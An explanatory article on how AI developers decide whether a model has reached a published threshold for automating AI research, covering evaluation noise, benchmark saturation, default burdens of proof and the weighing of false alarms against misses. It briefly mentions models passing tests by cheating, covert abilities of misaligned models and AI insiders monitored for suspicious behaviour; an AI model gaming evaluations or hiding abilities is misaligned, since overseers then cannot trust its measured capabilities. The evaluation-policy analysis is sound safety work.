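# Deciding whether an AI system has reached a research capability level when the evidence is noisy

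## What it means to declare a capability level reached

A capability threshold is a written description of something an AI system might become able to do, such as the whole job of a company's research staff. The developer publishes it before any system has that ability, together with the precautions it intends to take once one does. A declaration is the yes-or-no judgment that a particular system has reached the threshold. Developers set thresholds for hacking and for help with biological weapons, as well as for research ability, which means the ability to speed up or take over the development of better AI systems.

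Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for watching AI research in particular. Automating AI research could very quickly bring on every other danger in the policy. The field also suits the strengths of current systems, and testers can assess ability in it more easily than in robotics or weapons development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that research might accelerate until the company's oversight methods are no longer sufficient, putting human control of the AI system, among other things, at risk.

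A major reason to define capability levels early is to leave time to prepare. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the levels in it, and has since described the purpose as spotting progress and planning how to respond. The framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. OpenAI justifies High partly by the work that must be finished before Critical, because security work has to start before the security is needed. Defining a level before seeing any scores also gives a developer less room to redefine it if declaring it reached turns out to be burdensome.

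Some room for judgment remains. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI does choose scores in advance for its automated tests, and calls them "indicative thresholds". A line is a score like this, which stands in for the written threshold on one particular test. Crossing OpenAI's line does not by itself decide whether a model has reached the written threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, considers the scores along with everything else it knows and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects.

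### What follows from a declaration

OpenAI's framework requires security controls of a set standard once a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, which means roughly that the model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant. At the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. These terms date from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way, but the two levels were still in use that November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) declared that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement and that its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. Mowshowitz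 (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited the company for declaring the level when it could have avoided doing so, but doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most.

Anthropic plans a wider range of responses to its own threshold. The company will fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI-development work, and have AI systems search those logs for security problems and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It will also systematically test whether its models have picked up dangerous tendencies. Anthropic recommends further measures to the whole industry, including protection against thieves backed by leading states, but does not commit to following those recommendations while its competitors don't. A stricter commitment applies if Anthropic has a model over the threshold, or is about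 to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment lapses if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead.

A declaration can also make outside review compulsory. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with some passages redacted. For most models, the company is working towards outside review of these reports. Once it concludes that a model crosses the automated-research threshold, it must get outside review of any report whose redactions would stop an outside reader from judging the conclusions. At least one external reviewer then receives a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. If Anthropic concludes that a model has not crossed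 the threshold, it has no duty to let an outsider check that conclusion.

Governments have an interest too. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company kept its older framework as the foundation, so thresholds that began as its own promises are now part of its response to regulators.

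All this costs developers money and time. Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing. In 2026, while the evidence was still only suggestive, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in its model Astra. It then ran more evaluations, and on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it declared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity met, with stronger safeguards to follow.

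### Why the evidence is thin

Testing a model on realistic research tasks takes longer than giving it a multiple-choice exam, which can cover thousands of questions in an afternoon. A research task may involve learning an unfamiliar code base, running an experiment, working out why it failed and running a better one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how it tests models on such tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff connect the model to software tools, adjust the set-up on a small practice set, and then launch six separate runs at every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check for runs in which the model passed by cheating.

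Comparing the model with humans costs even more. METR rates the difficulty of most of its tasks by paying skilled professionals to do them and timing the successful attempts. If a suite (the set of tasks used to score the model) has 20 tasks that each take an expert two eight-hour days, a single human attempt at every task takes 320 hours of expert time. A single attempt is also a poor guide to how well another expert would do.

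Large suites exist, but only a small part of one may bear on research ability, because a task that every leading model passes doesn't help distinguish them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR-style results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, with difficulty climbing steadily only beyond that. As of May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours of human work were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

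METR has since added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who scored the results, considered none of the AI designs useful. Such a task tests research judgment much better than a coding puzzle with an answer key, but scoring it uses up the time of the experts whose work is in question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are "getting harder to measure".

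### Thirteen passes out of twenty

Suppose a developer runs a model once on each of 20 research tasks, which it either passes or fails. The tasks are independent, meaning that a given model's result on one does not change its odds of passing another. The developer has set the passing score at 60%, or 12 tasks, and the model passes 13. Assume for now that a true pass rate of 60% or more counts as reaching the capability level.

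The *measured score* is the share of tasks the model passed in the test, here 13 out of 20, or 65%. The *true score* is the pass rate it would show over an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind, which nobody can observe. The two can easily differ. For example, a model with a true score of 60% would pass 13 or more of 20 tasks about 42% of the time.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the gap between them. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, the estimate is

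$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20}} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points. The model cleared the line by 5 points, less than half a standard error. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the standard error would take 80 tasks.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true score about 95 times in 100 over many repetitions of the test. The simplest interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured score, which here gives 44% to 86%. The Wilson interval, which works better with small samples, gives 43% to 82%.

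Direct calculation gives about the same range. For each possible true score, the table shows the chance of scoring at least as high as this model did and the chance of scoring no higher.

| True pass rate | Chance of 13 or more passes | Chance of 13 or fewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 99% |
| 45% | 6% | 98% |
| 50% | 13% | 94% |
| 60% | 42% | 75% |
| 70% | 77% | 39% |
| 80% | 97% | 9% |
| 85% | 99% | 2% |

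A score of 13 would be surprisingly high for a model that truly passes 40% of such tasks and surprisingly low for one that truly passes 85%. It would be unsurprising for a model between those extremes, including one that fails more often than it passes and one that succeeds four times in five. A reviewer with only these numbers could therefore defend concluding either that the model has reached the level or that it hasn't.

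Reviewers usually have other information besides the scores. A *prior probability* is how likely someone thinks a claim is before seeing the new scores, and a *posterior probability* is how likely they should think it is afterwards. For example, a reviewer might believe that the true score is either 50% or 70% and give each a prior probability of one half. A model with a true score of 70% passes exactly 13 tasks 16.4% of the time, and a model with a true score of 50% does so 7.4% of the time. The posterior probability of the higher score is therefore 16.4 / (16.4 + 7.4), or about 69%, which is a modest increase from 50%.

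A declaration can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is declaring a threshold reached when it has not been. A model with a true score of 50% will pass 12 or more tasks, and so meet the line, about one time in four. A *miss* is failing to declare a threshold that the model has reached. A model with a true score of 70% will pass 11 or fewer, and so fall below the line, about one time in nine.

The model would have scored higher or lower on another 20 tasks of the same kind. It can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third of them, always failed about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The standard error of 0.11 covers both sources of noise, provided the 20 tasks are a random draw. But it is closer to a minimum than to the full error, because it leaves out mistakes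 by graders, who may let a cheat through or disagree about an open-ended answer. If the threshold is based on expert performance, it also leaves out the uncertainty from having only a few expert attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened METR's confidence intervals for individual models by 14%.

Real results also fall this close to the line. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A doubling of the pace is one of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold, so the estimate is almost exactly on the line, with plausible values well to either side. The evidence was also harder to interpret than 20 passes and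 fails. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

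## Turning a written threshold into a claim that can be tested

The 20-task example assumed that a true score of 60% means the system has the capability. A developer has to justify that assumption. They make several choices in turning a sentence in a policy into a score on a test, and any of them can change the verdict as easily as a few lucky passes can.

Three leading developers have published thresholds for AI research. The table summarizes those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (in force since July 2026), OpenAI's framework (adopted in April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

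| Developer and level | Doing the work | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress at double the earlier rate, observed or expected, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No condition |
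| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Could fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at comparable cost | AI has already sped up AI development substantially beyond historical rates |

For Anthropic, and at OpenAI's Critical level, meeting either condition is enough. Google DeepMind treats its two conditions as separate levels.

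### A model's ability or a trend

The ability to do the work is a property of the model, so testers can examine it by giving the model some of the work. Anthropic's version is demanding because the model has to be able to replace the whole research staff. A model that handled nearly every task but could not choose a research direction would fall short. Cost also matters, since a model that did the job at four times the cost of the staff would count but one that cost twenty times as much would not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had included a much lower level, the ability to do the work of one entry-level remote researcher.

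OpenAI's High level concerns how much a model helps researchers who remain in their jobs. The comparison is with 2024, so the threshold does not rise as researchers get used to better assistants. OpenAI applies it to each model separately, which is how GPT-6.2 Astra could meet it while GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The Critical level is harder to define precisely. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that current systems already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from these systems.

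No test of a single model can establish that the pace of progress has doubled, because pace is a trend. Someone has to choose a measure of progress, decide what the pace would otherwise have been, and work out the cause of any difference. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase, so the pace has doubled if that much progress happens in one year. Making researchers twice as productive might not double the pace, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the output.

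The new pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Because the test applies to the overall pace, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown that had other causes. Because the wording is "observe or expect", the company can declare the threshold met based on a forecast, before any doubling appears in the data.

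These differences in wording could lead to different verdicts on the same facts. Suppose progress ran at three times its old pace for a year, probably because of AI. That would exceed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but fall short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. Whether it met Google DeepMind's threshold would be debatable, because that threshold has no number. The numbers differ partly because the companies are marking different points on the way to the same danger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August 2026 report as calling the doubling a potential early warning. Anthropic worries most about an increase equivalent to between a thousand and ten billion times the computing power within a year.

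### CoBench and the 85% line

Companies won't remove their researchers to find out whether a model can replace them, so they have to use a test instead. Anthropic built one called CoBench from internal problems that its staff had already solved. The model being tested has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic left out problems that its model Claude Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably.

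According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, a more capable internal model, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Even with only 20 tasks, a model with a true score of 85% would pass 13 or fewer about 2% of the time, and Model 2's score is slightly lower than 13 out of 20. The 85% figure is more open to doubt, because Mowshowitz relays it as the company's opinion.

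Anthropic could support the 85% figure by giving the same problems to its own researchers, with the same information and a time limit. Its staff eventually solved all of them collectively, but we don't know how many a single researcher would solve. If a typical researcher diagnosed 60%, the bar would be too high, because Model 2 would already match them on this kind of work. If a typical researcher diagnosed 95%, the bar would be too low.

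The filter also makes the 85% line hard to interpret unless we know how many easy problems Anthropic removed. Suppose Anthropic began with 100 problems and removed 70 that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Its 54.8% on the remaining 30 would then mean about 86% on the original set, which is over the line. If it could reliably diagnose only 10, the same 54.8% on the other 90 would mean about 59%.

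Even with a well-chosen cutoff, CoBench tests only diagnosis, which is one part of research. Researchers also decide which questions are worth asking and which results to believe. The benchmark includes only problems that somebody has solved.

A different proxy might give a different impression of the same model. On Anthropic's capability index, a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On CoBench, it beat Mythos Preview by 8 points and Mythos 5 by more than 12. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a full range of general skills. If so, CoBench is the better guide to research ability, which is a reason to prefer tests taken from the job itself.

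The assumption Anthropic needs about the 85% threshold depends on what it wants to conclude. To conclude that Model 2 cannot replace the staff, it needs to assume that any model able to replace them would score at least 85%. To conclude that a future model can replace them, it would need to assume the converse, that any model scoring at least 85% could do the whole job. The converse is much harder to defend, because a model that is excellent at diagnosing problems might still be unable to choose what to work on next.

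### Ruling in, ruling out and the middle

A test can be good for ruling a capability in (showing that the model has it) but useless for ruling it out (showing that the model lacks it), or the reverse. Anthropic's 2025 policy relied on this difference for AI research. The company would consider a model below both of its research thresholds if the model could not carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because a model that cannot do a day's engineering unaided is not going to replace a researcher. Success on these tasks does not show that a model could replace a researcher, so a pass would only have led Anthropic to begin testing for the full thresholds.

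Evidence often neither rules a capability in nor rules it out. In the 20-task example, suppose a result rules the capability out if the whole 95% Wilson interval lies below the 60% line, and rules it in if the whole interval lies above. Seven passes or fewer then rule it out, and 17 or more rule it in. Every score from 8 to 16 is inconclusive, including the model's 13. Even a model with a true score of 75%, well over the line, would get an inconclusive score about 77% of the time.

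A developer still has to give a verdict in these cases, so it needs a default. It can declare the capability reached with 8 passes if it presumes the capability is present until ruled out, but it needs 17 if it presumes the capability is absent until ruled in. The choice of default can therefore matter far more than moving the threshold by a task or two.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. Anthropic soon had to apply this rule to two models it was about to release, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It had to decide whether either could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. If so, the model needed stricter protections against misuse and theft, which Anthropic calls the ASL-3 Standard.

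Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with the models, reports that one team tested them and a second team criticised its findings. The testers scored several versions of each model from different points in training, and the company's leaders saw every version's results as a precaution. Opus 4 did better than earlier models at tasks involved in acquiring a virus, and several outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from anything they had tested before.

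Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out that the model had the capability, though it had not concluded that the model did. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next standard up. Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3 and stayed at ASL-2. If the default had been to assume the capability was absent until shown to be present, the same evidence would have left Opus 4 at ASL-2 as well.

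This treatment also let Anthropic take precautions against a danger it had not established, and continue testing, without declaring that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI took a similar intermediate step over Astra's hacking ability.

The wording of Anthropic's current research threshold leans the other way. The company will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. Read literally, this means an inconclusive result no longer counts as meeting the threshold. Anthropic must still explain its reasoning in its regular risk reports, even in a close case.

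A borderline case can still be judged a "no". In 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. It also said that the judgment was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

It also matters who judges whether the burden of proof has been met. According to the essay on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only category of danger in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, that had no external evaluator. Outside bodies, including government institutes, had evaluated the model's biological and hacking abilities. The essay proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has reached the threshold, since OpenAI has a large commercial interest in continuing development.

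### When a suite stops being informative

A suite is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish a model that can barely do the tasks from a far better one. In particular, a saturated suite can't be used to rule out that a model has reached the capability level, because that requires a score that a sufficiently capable model would be unlikely to get.

A benchmark can stop providing evidence against a capability between one model and the next. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles METR's results on seven machine-learning engineering tasks, where the success rate is 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. While models were failing half of these tasks, Anthropic could cite the failures as evidence that they were not ready to replace researchers, but it can no longer do so. Near-perfect scores don't show that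 a model has the capability, either. After releasing several stronger models, Anthropic still judged Claude Fable 5.1 to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", and reported that METR's external testing was consistent with its assessment of research risk.

If nothing is ruled in or out, the result for every new model is inconclusive, and the decision follows the default. This was already a concern in the August report. According to a news story about the report, carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic said its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. The company lowered its confidence in its assessment but still concluded that its models did not meet the threshold.

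Adding harder tasks helps for a while. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. To rule out a long horizon, a reviewer needs a reliable upper bound, and the upper bound is poor if the suite has few tasks that the model fails. On METR's old suite, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper bound to 2.3 times the estimate. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. METR estimated the rest, so part of the improvement depends on guesses about how hard the new tasks are.

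The pace of progress limits how long such repairs last. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original results the time horizon doubled every four months. At that rate, making the longest tasks in a suite eight times longer would keep the suite useful for one more year. Any experts METR paid to attempt those tasks would also need eight times as long.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, therefore went beyond task length by adding tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Every model failed at designing evaluations, which is part of some researchers' jobs. That failure is good evidence that a model can't fully replace those researchers, even if it passes every coding task. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

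Removing the problems that Mythos Preview solved easily helps keep CoBench from saturating. Anthropic could repeat the filtering with each stronger model, but it would then have to set a new threshold each time, and scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

### Whether to have yes-or-no thresholds at all

Anthropic has been moving away from fixed tests. In 2024 it stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It said that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It moved further from fixed tests when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of that model's system card, lists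 less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall risk among the changes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first of the new documents, which are supposed to cover what the models can do, how that could lead to harm, what precautions are in place and how much risk remains. This format suits abilities that grow by degrees, because a model just below a threshold is hardly safer than one just above it. It also lets readers see what a conclusion depends on. The August report argues that the risk from misaligned models is low, and the first of its supporting claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. A reviewer who doubts it can challenge that claim directly, which would be impossible if the report said only "threshold not met". Outside review can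 also change the argument. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards.

The main argument for a yes-or-no threshold is that it limits the developer's discretion. A company under pressure to release a model will find reasons to discount a particular result. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even then, but expects that they often won't. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. He still thinks developers should be able to relax thresholds, because they will never adopt strict ones that they can't loosen later. But he thinks the evidence for relaxing a threshold should be strong, especially when a model is about to cross it.

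Overall risk arguments give a company even more room to reach the conclusion it wants. Mowshowitz complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so the final rating is partly a matter of feel. In August, Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz also found places in the August report where Anthropic concedes an objection and then reaches the same conclusion anyway. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, warning that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but no such system governs all the leading developers yet.

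A company can use both thresholds and risk arguments, because some of the decisions that follow are yes or no, such as whether to commission an outside review. Anthropic kept a binary research threshold for such decisions, although it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Risk arguments are better suited to deciding how strong the precautions should be, and thresholds to ensuring that a company cannot argue its way out of certain duties. One way to combine them, suggested in Anthropic's policy, is to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding precautions. A wrong answer at any one of them would then do less harm than a wrong answer at a single large step.

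## Weighing a false alarm against a miss

When the evidence is inconclusive, a developer will sometimes be wrong whichever default it adopts. It should therefore decide how much evidence to require before declaring that a system has reached the capability level by weighing the harm each kind of error would do. If a false alarm would waste a week of staff time and a miss would let thieves copy a dangerous model, it makes sense to declare the level reached on fairly weak evidence.

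### From costs to a cut-off

Let $p$ be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has reached the threshold. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. A developer that declares is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$. If it doesn't declare, its expected cost is $p\,C_M$. Declaring is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_M$, which rearranges to

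$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}.$$

The cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either. If a miss is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off probability is $1/(1+r)$.

The reviewer in the 20-task example, who began with even odds on true scores of 50% and 70%, ended up about 69% sure that the model was over the line. The right verdict at 69% depends on the cost ratio:

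| Cost ratio | Meaning | Declare above | Verdict at 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A miss is nine times as costly | 10% | Declare |
| 1 | The errors are equally costly | 50% | Declare |
| 1/3 | A false alarm is three times as costly | 75% | Don't declare |

A reviewer can also use the formula to infer from a developer's decision how it weighs the two errors. If a developer accepts the 69% figure and still doesn't declare, it is acting as if a false alarm were more than twice as bad as a miss, and the reviewer can ask it to defend that weighting.

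Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived cut-offs for them in this way. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the basic rule, which is that doctors should treat if the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Both are differences between outcomes with and without treatment. The harm from a wrong declaration should be measured as a difference too. Safeguards cost money even when a model needs them, so a developer that fails to recognize that a model has reached the threshold saves that money, and the net harm of the miss is the resulting harm minus the saving.

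Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same fact twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent. A similar mistake is easy to make with AI. A reviewer who thinks a model would be harmless in practice might lower both the probability that it has reached the threshold and the estimated harm from a miss. If the threshold describes an ability, the reviewer should lower only the estimated harm.

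### Who should choose the cost ratio

The formula makes a verdict that sounds factual depend on a value judgment. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is unavoidable. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values*, calls the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

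One objection is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, which is a judgment of the same kind. Even so, a testing team can still usefully report that the probability is between 60% and 75% and let the people responsible for the consequences decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. But the testers have to make some value judgments themselves, such as how strictly to grade a model that passes a task by a dubious shortcut, because stricter grading makes a false alarm less likely and a miss more likely.

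Rudner advised being precise about these judgments, because people who make them unconsciously make them haphazardly. For a developer, that means writing down how bad a miss would be relative to a false alarm before it sees the scores. Otherwise it can choose whichever weighting gives the verdict it wants.

### What each error costs, and who pays

| Error | Cost | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
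| False alarm | Delayed development or release | The developer, and customers who wait for the model |
| False alarm | Unneeded security and monitoring | The developer, including researchers who work more slowly |
| False alarm | Lost credibility | The developer, and anyone who later has to issue a real warning |
| Miss | Missing safeguards | The public, through theft, misuse or loss of control |
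| Miss | Late warning | Governments, outside reviewers and other companies, which have less time to prepare |

The developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, but other people bear most of the loss from a miss. Suppose a false alarm causes 10 units of loss, all borne by the developer, and a miss causes 90, of which the developer bears only 10. For society, a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer should declare that the system has reached the capability level at any probability above 10%. It would wait until the probability passed 50% if it counted only its own losses. This is one reason Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, wanted regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators may disagree with one another, too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people differ in how willing they are to tolerate needless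 audits or dangerous companies escaping scrutiny.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the company has promised to do in response. If OpenAI mistakenly declared that a model had reached its Critical level, it would halt development. If Anthropic made the same mistake at its research threshold, it would mostly do security work, monitoring and outside review, which have some value even if the model falls short. A probability high enough to justify a declaration at Anthropic might therefore be too low to justify one at OpenAI.

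The harm from a miss depends on how long the miss lasts. Anthropic could correct it in its next risk report, a few months later. That may be soon enough if the missing precaution is an audit, but if it is stronger security, someone could steal the model in the meantime, and the company couldn't get the copy back. A delay of a few months also matters more if AI is speeding up research, because capabilities would have advanced further since the last reliable assessment by the time the company noticed.

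The harm from a miss depends partly on what competitors have released. If another company has already released an equally capable model, one more unprotected model may do little additional harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that this reasoning could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many AI organisations now measure risk relative to a baseline, but their baselines differ. Two developers could therefore calculate very different amounts of harm from the same miss.

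### The argument that misses are worse

A false alarm wastes money and time, whereas a miss can contribute to an irreversible catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the possible harm is more serious and less reversible. Some regulators go further and set disproportionately strict limits on large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the maximum allowed likelihood of an accident that kills 100 people is a hundred times lower than for one that kills 10.

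AI companies have sometimes behaved as if they accepted this argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards in 2025, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, because testing could not rule out that a model would help novices develop biological weapons. Acting on a danger that can't be ruled out implies treating a miss as much worse than a false alarm.

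The best objection to giving misses more weight than false alarms is that, taken too far, it justifies declaring that every model has reached the capability level. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for a declaration is a 0.1% probability that the model has reached the level, and hardly any capable model could be shown to fall below that. Governments and staff would then learn almost nothing about a model from a declaration.

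Evaluators can avoid this by multiplying the harm of a catastrophe by the chance that a miss would cause it. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, and going without the safeguards raises its probability by a tenth of a percentage point, then a miss does 10 times as much expected harm as a false alarm, and the cut-off is about 9%. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict.

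Nobody can estimate that likelihood well. Koessler and colleagues concede that there is little data from past incidents and that expert judgment is a less reliable substitute. They therefore recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Researchers have since proposed numerical tiers of risk, models of specific scenarios and panels to bring in the public's views. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers still mostly use capability thresholds. By contrast, the American aviation regulator has a numerical limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

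A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often good enough. If reviewers can agree only that a miss is between 3 and 100 times as bad, the cut-off for declaring that the system has reached the level lies somewhere between 1% and 25%. A probability of 69% is above that whole range, so they should still declare. They need a better estimate only if the probability falls between 1% and 25%.

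A developer can also build caution into the decision twice. Koessler and colleagues would set the threshold below their best estimate of where the danger begins, to leave a margin of safety. A developer that does this and also declares the threshold reached at a probability of 10% may be much more cautious than it intended.

### The argument that false alarms erode the response

Suppose a developer declares that a system has reached the capability level whenever the estimated probability exceeds 10%. If most of its declarations rest on probabilities only slightly above that cut-off, nearly nine in ten will be false alarms. Staff who have worked under strict security needlessly may resist it the next time, and officials may stop paying attention. Competitors could cite the false alarms to argue that capability thresholds waste money. Bengio and colleagues describe a related danger for governments,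 which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early.

Lost trust belongs in the formula with the other harms from a false alarm, but it has to be large to change the verdict. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of direct harm and a miss does 9. If each false alarm also has a 1-in-20 chance of making people ignore a later, correct declaration, it does a further 0.45 units of harm on average, and the cut-off for declaring rises from 10% to about 14%. To raise the cut-off to 50%, each false alarm would have to do 8 units of harm on top of the direct 1, nearly as much as a miss. AI developers have made too few declarations for anyone to know how quickly people would lose trust.

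A developer can also limit the damage from a false alarm by being honest about how confident it is. Anthropic had called its protections for Claude Opus 4 provisional, so evidence that the model was harmless would not have embarrassed the company. A false alarm about research ability is also often just premature. If models keep improving, a later one will probably reach the level, and the security work will already be under way. That helps much less if the declaration has halted development, because the company can't recover the lost months.

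A low cut-off also gives the developer a strong incentive to report a lower probability, such as 8% if it would have to act at 10%. Koessler and colleagues raise the same worry about limits on risk, and suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest splitting a danger into steps and having different people estimate each one, which makes it harder for any of them to aim for a particular total.

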